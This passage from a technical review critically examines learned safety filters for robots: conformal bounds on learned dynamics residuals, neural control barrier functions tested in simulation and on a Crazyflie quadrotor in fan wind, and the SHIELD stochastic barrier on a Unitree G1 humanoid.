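The weights reduce the effect of drift but do not remove it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the guarantee as

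coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢTVᵢ,

where 1 − α is the target and w̃ᵢ is the weight of the i-th past example as a share of the total. TVᵢ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here it compares the data in their original order with the data after the i-th example and the new one have traded places. If the weighted sum is 0.2, a 60 percent target guarantees only 40 percent.

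Pan and colleagues state the guarantee as 1 − α, without the drift term, although they designed the method for disturbances that change over time. A single flight is not enough to measure the missing term, because the term depends on how the data would vary over many flights. The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time, so it does not give the probability that a whole flight stays safe. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) works towards coverage over several steps.

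### From state errors to residual errors

Calibration requires the errors in d̂, but no sensor measures the true residual. Pan and colleagues offer two solutions. The first estimates the residual from the change between successive measured states, which brings back numerical differentiation and makes the bound approximate.

The second uses only errors in predicted states. If a state prediction is wrong by at most q with a probability of at least 1 − α/2, their theorem says that with a probability of at least 1 − α the residual error is at most

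(L_t l_t + L_h l_h)/2 + (L_h + 2)q.

The Lipschitz constants L_t and L_h limit how fast the true and learned residuals change with the state, and l_t and l_h limit how fast the true and predicted states change over time. The idea behind the proof is that, under these limits, a large residual error would persist long enough to cause a large error in the predicted state, so small state errors imply a small residual error.

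A designer can limit L_h through the way the network is built, but L_t is a property of the unknown residual. Pan and colleagues knew L_t in simulation because they had written the equations. An engineer would have to guess it for air from a fan or for a gust.

The theorem also does not apply to the errors that the algorithm measures, because its proof follows a prediction for a full second and the algorithm predicts only one sample ahead, or 0.01 seconds in the simulations. Suppose the model misses a constant acceleration of 1 m/s². After one sample, the predicted speed is wrong by 0.01 m/s. The residual is constant, so L_t and L_h are zero and the formula reduces to 2q, which bounds the missing acceleration by 0.02 m/s², fifty times too little. Repeating the proof over a sampling interval Δt replaces 2q with q/Δt. This bound is correct for the example, but dividing by a short interval amplifies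 sensor noise again.

D leaves two further gaps. It limits the error in the residual's values but not in its slopes, which the filter takes from the network as if they were exact. And d̂ depends only on the state, although some model errors grow with the command. For example, a payload, which Pan and colleagues name as a typical disturbance, also changes how much acceleration a given thrust produces.

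### Simulations with a 60 percent target

Coverage is the share of time in which the true residual is within the bound. The simulations used a coverage target of only 60 percent, because a higher target made the robot too cautious at the start. The table gives the results for the single sphere with the alternating force, averaged over ten trials.

| Filter | Time inside the sphere | Average distance from its surface | Coverage |
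|---|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier without learning | 0% | 1.59 m | 100% |
| Adaptive barrier, tuned | 42.5% | 0.28 m | – |
| Neural Barrier, approximate bound | 0% | 0.36 m | 64% |
| Same, network trained beforehand | 0% | 0.16 m | 70% |
| Neural Barrier, bound from the theorem | 0% | 2.62 m | 97% |

With the approximate bound, the learned filter kept the vehicle out of the sphere and let it fly much closer than the robust barrier did. With the theorem's bound, the learned filter kept the vehicle farther away than the robust barrier did, so learning brought no benefit. Pan and colleagues attribute this extra distance mainly to the Lipschitz constants.

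There were no violations with either bound across three kinds of force and two obstacle layouts. However, ten safe trials in one scenario are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent there. Average coverage with the approximate bound ranged from 57 to 82 percent, so it sometimes fell slightly short of the target. Coverage was lower at the start and took about ten seconds of data to reach the intended level.

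The bound was wrong more than a third of the time in some scenarios, yet the robot never entered a forbidden region. This is plausible because a residual slightly outside the bound for a hundredth of a second barely moves the robot, and some errors push it away from danger. The perfect record does not confirm the stated probability, because the safety in these runs came partly from features of the task that the theorem does not describe.

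### A 38-gram quadrotor in the wind

The hardware tests used a Crazyflie, a 38-gram quadrotor. It followed a figure eight around two obstacles and had to keep its centre at least one metre from the centre of each. Three box fans produced a wind of 7.6 m/s across part of the course, and a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position. The coverage target was 90 percent. All the flights used the approximate bound, so they did not test the theorem.

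| Filter | Time too close to an obstacle | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier without learning | 0.06% | 27 cm |
| Adaptive barrier, functions that vary with position | 53.1% | 6 cm |
| Adaptive barrier, constant functions | 53.0% | 6 cm |
| Neural Barrier, learning starts after 4 s of data | 1.43% | 18 cm |
| Neural Barrier, learning starts after 20 s of data | 0.38% | 16 cm |
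| Neural Barrier, first stage of training beforehand | 0.41% | 14 cm |
| Neural Barrier, second stage of training beforehand | 1.38% | 12 cm |

These are averages over five trials per filter. Pan and colleagues write that their pre-trained controller preserved safety throughout, but every learned version broke the limit part of the time. In a 150-second flight, 0.38 percent is about 0.6 seconds and 1.43 percent is about two seconds. At its worst point, the version that started learning after four seconds of data went an average of about 12 cm past the limit, and the one that waited 20 seconds went less than 1 cm past it.

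The adaptive barriers did far worse, as expected, because neither set of known functions they assume can describe a fan's airflow that covers only part of the course. The learned filters let the quadrotor fly 9 to 15 cm closer to the limit on average than the robust barrier did, but they also broke the limit more often. The ranking among the learned versions could be due to chance, since there were five trials and no published spread for these figures. Nobody could check the 90 percent coverage in flight because the true residual was unknown.

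### The same network without a bound

The 2025 version used the same kind of network and training, and its simulations had the same circle, sphere and forces, but its filter treated the learned residual as exact. With the alternating force, the robot was inside the sphere 52 percent of the time when the network learned online. Training the network beforehand eliminated violations for the two constant forces, but with the alternating force the robot was inside the sphere 69 percent of the time.

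All these figures fell to zero when the bound was added. The newer simulations also raised both barrier rates from 2 to 3 per second, so the bound may not account for the whole reduction. Higher rates alone reduce the overshoot but would not be expected to eliminate it.

In their flight tests, Pan and colleagues used a smaller fan that produced a 5 m/s wind. The quadrotor's reference path was a circle entirely inside the forbidden region. The table gives averages over ten trials, measured on the parts of the circle where the wind had a strong effect.

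| Filter | Time inside the forbidden region |
|---|---|
| High-order barrier, nominal model | 31.1% |
| Adaptive barriers | 45.4–47.2% |
| Learned residual, online | 35.3% |
| Learned residual, trained beforehand | 15.9% |

Learning during the flight did slightly worse than the nominal version, which ignored the wind, and led to deeper violations, about 33 cm at worst compared with 19 cm. The network had little data at first, but the filter relied on its predictions anyway. After the first minute, the learned version stayed closer to the boundary and followed a steadier path than the nominal one.

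The 35.3 percent here can't be compared directly with the 0.38 percent in the later flights, because the two experiments differed in the wind, the path, the amount of data required before learning and the part of the flight that counted. No one has flown the two versions under the same conditions.

### A learned error distribution on a humanoid

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) leaves the robot's learned walking controller unchanged and filters the velocity commands it receives, as in the layered approach described earlier. In the reduced model, the robot moves at the commanded velocity plus a random error. A generative network, trained on about six minutes of walking without obstacles, produces samples of this error from the last four states and commands. The network is not retrained during operation, but its predictions change with the robot's recent motion.

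The system uses the samples twice. It subtracts their average from the command, so the robot follows the intended velocity more closely. It then applies a barrier condition to the expected value of h at the next step:

E[h(x_(k+1))] ≥ αh(x_k),

where α is now a number between 0 and 1, and a larger α is more cautious. To evaluate the left side quickly, the filter computes h at the average predicted position and subtracts a margin proportional to the variance in the direction of the obstacle.

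A condition on the average still permits bad luck. Yang and colleagues therefore bound the probability that h becomes negative at any of the next K steps. If the variance of h in one step is at most σ², and h never falls more than δ below its expected value, this probability is at most

e^(m/δ) · (V/(V + mδ))^((V + mδ)/δ²), with m = α^K h(x₀) and V = Kσ².

For example, with h(x₀) = 5, α = 0.99, K = 10, δ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the bound is 0.7 percent. In practice, the designer first chooses an acceptable risk, and the computer then finds the α that achieves it.

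For longer runs, Yang and colleagues repeat the calculation every K steps and add up the risks. Their simulation used K = 10 and steps of 0.01 seconds, so a 20-second run has 200 blocks of 10 steps. At a risk of 0.7 percent per block, the total exceeds 100 percent and so provides no guarantee.

The proof also assumes the true error distribution, but the filter uses the network's distribution, with no bound on the difference between them. Yang and colleagues estimate σ from recorded data and δ from the robot's longest step. They prove the formula for the variance margin only for a single obstacle. Legged robots also have to handle foot impacts. In *SafeMind*, Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026) use a similar variance margin on four-legged robots. They state that their guarantee holds between changes of ground contact and is not a proof for arbitrary sequences of impacts.

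In simulation, Yang and colleagues ran 100 trials of 2,000 steps each, with random obstacles and random disturbances of limited size. The violation rate, measured as the share of time steps with a negative h, stayed well below the chosen risk. However, the theorem concerns the chance of leaving the safe set at all. If one trial in 100 had a collision that lasted 20 steps, the violation rate would be 0.01 percent, although 1 percent of trials had left the safe set.

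The hardware tests used the Unitree G1 humanoid with two walking controllers, one supplied by the manufacturer and one trained by reinforcement learning. A laser scanner on the robot detected the obstacles. Without a filter, the robot hit obstacles while following the planned path. With an ordinary barrier, it either collided or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With the learned error model, it passed single and multiple obstacles without contact. Outdoors, it avoided people even when an operator steered it straight at them. Yang and colleagues do not say how many hardware trials they ran, so these results show that the method can work on a real humanoid, but not how often it fails.
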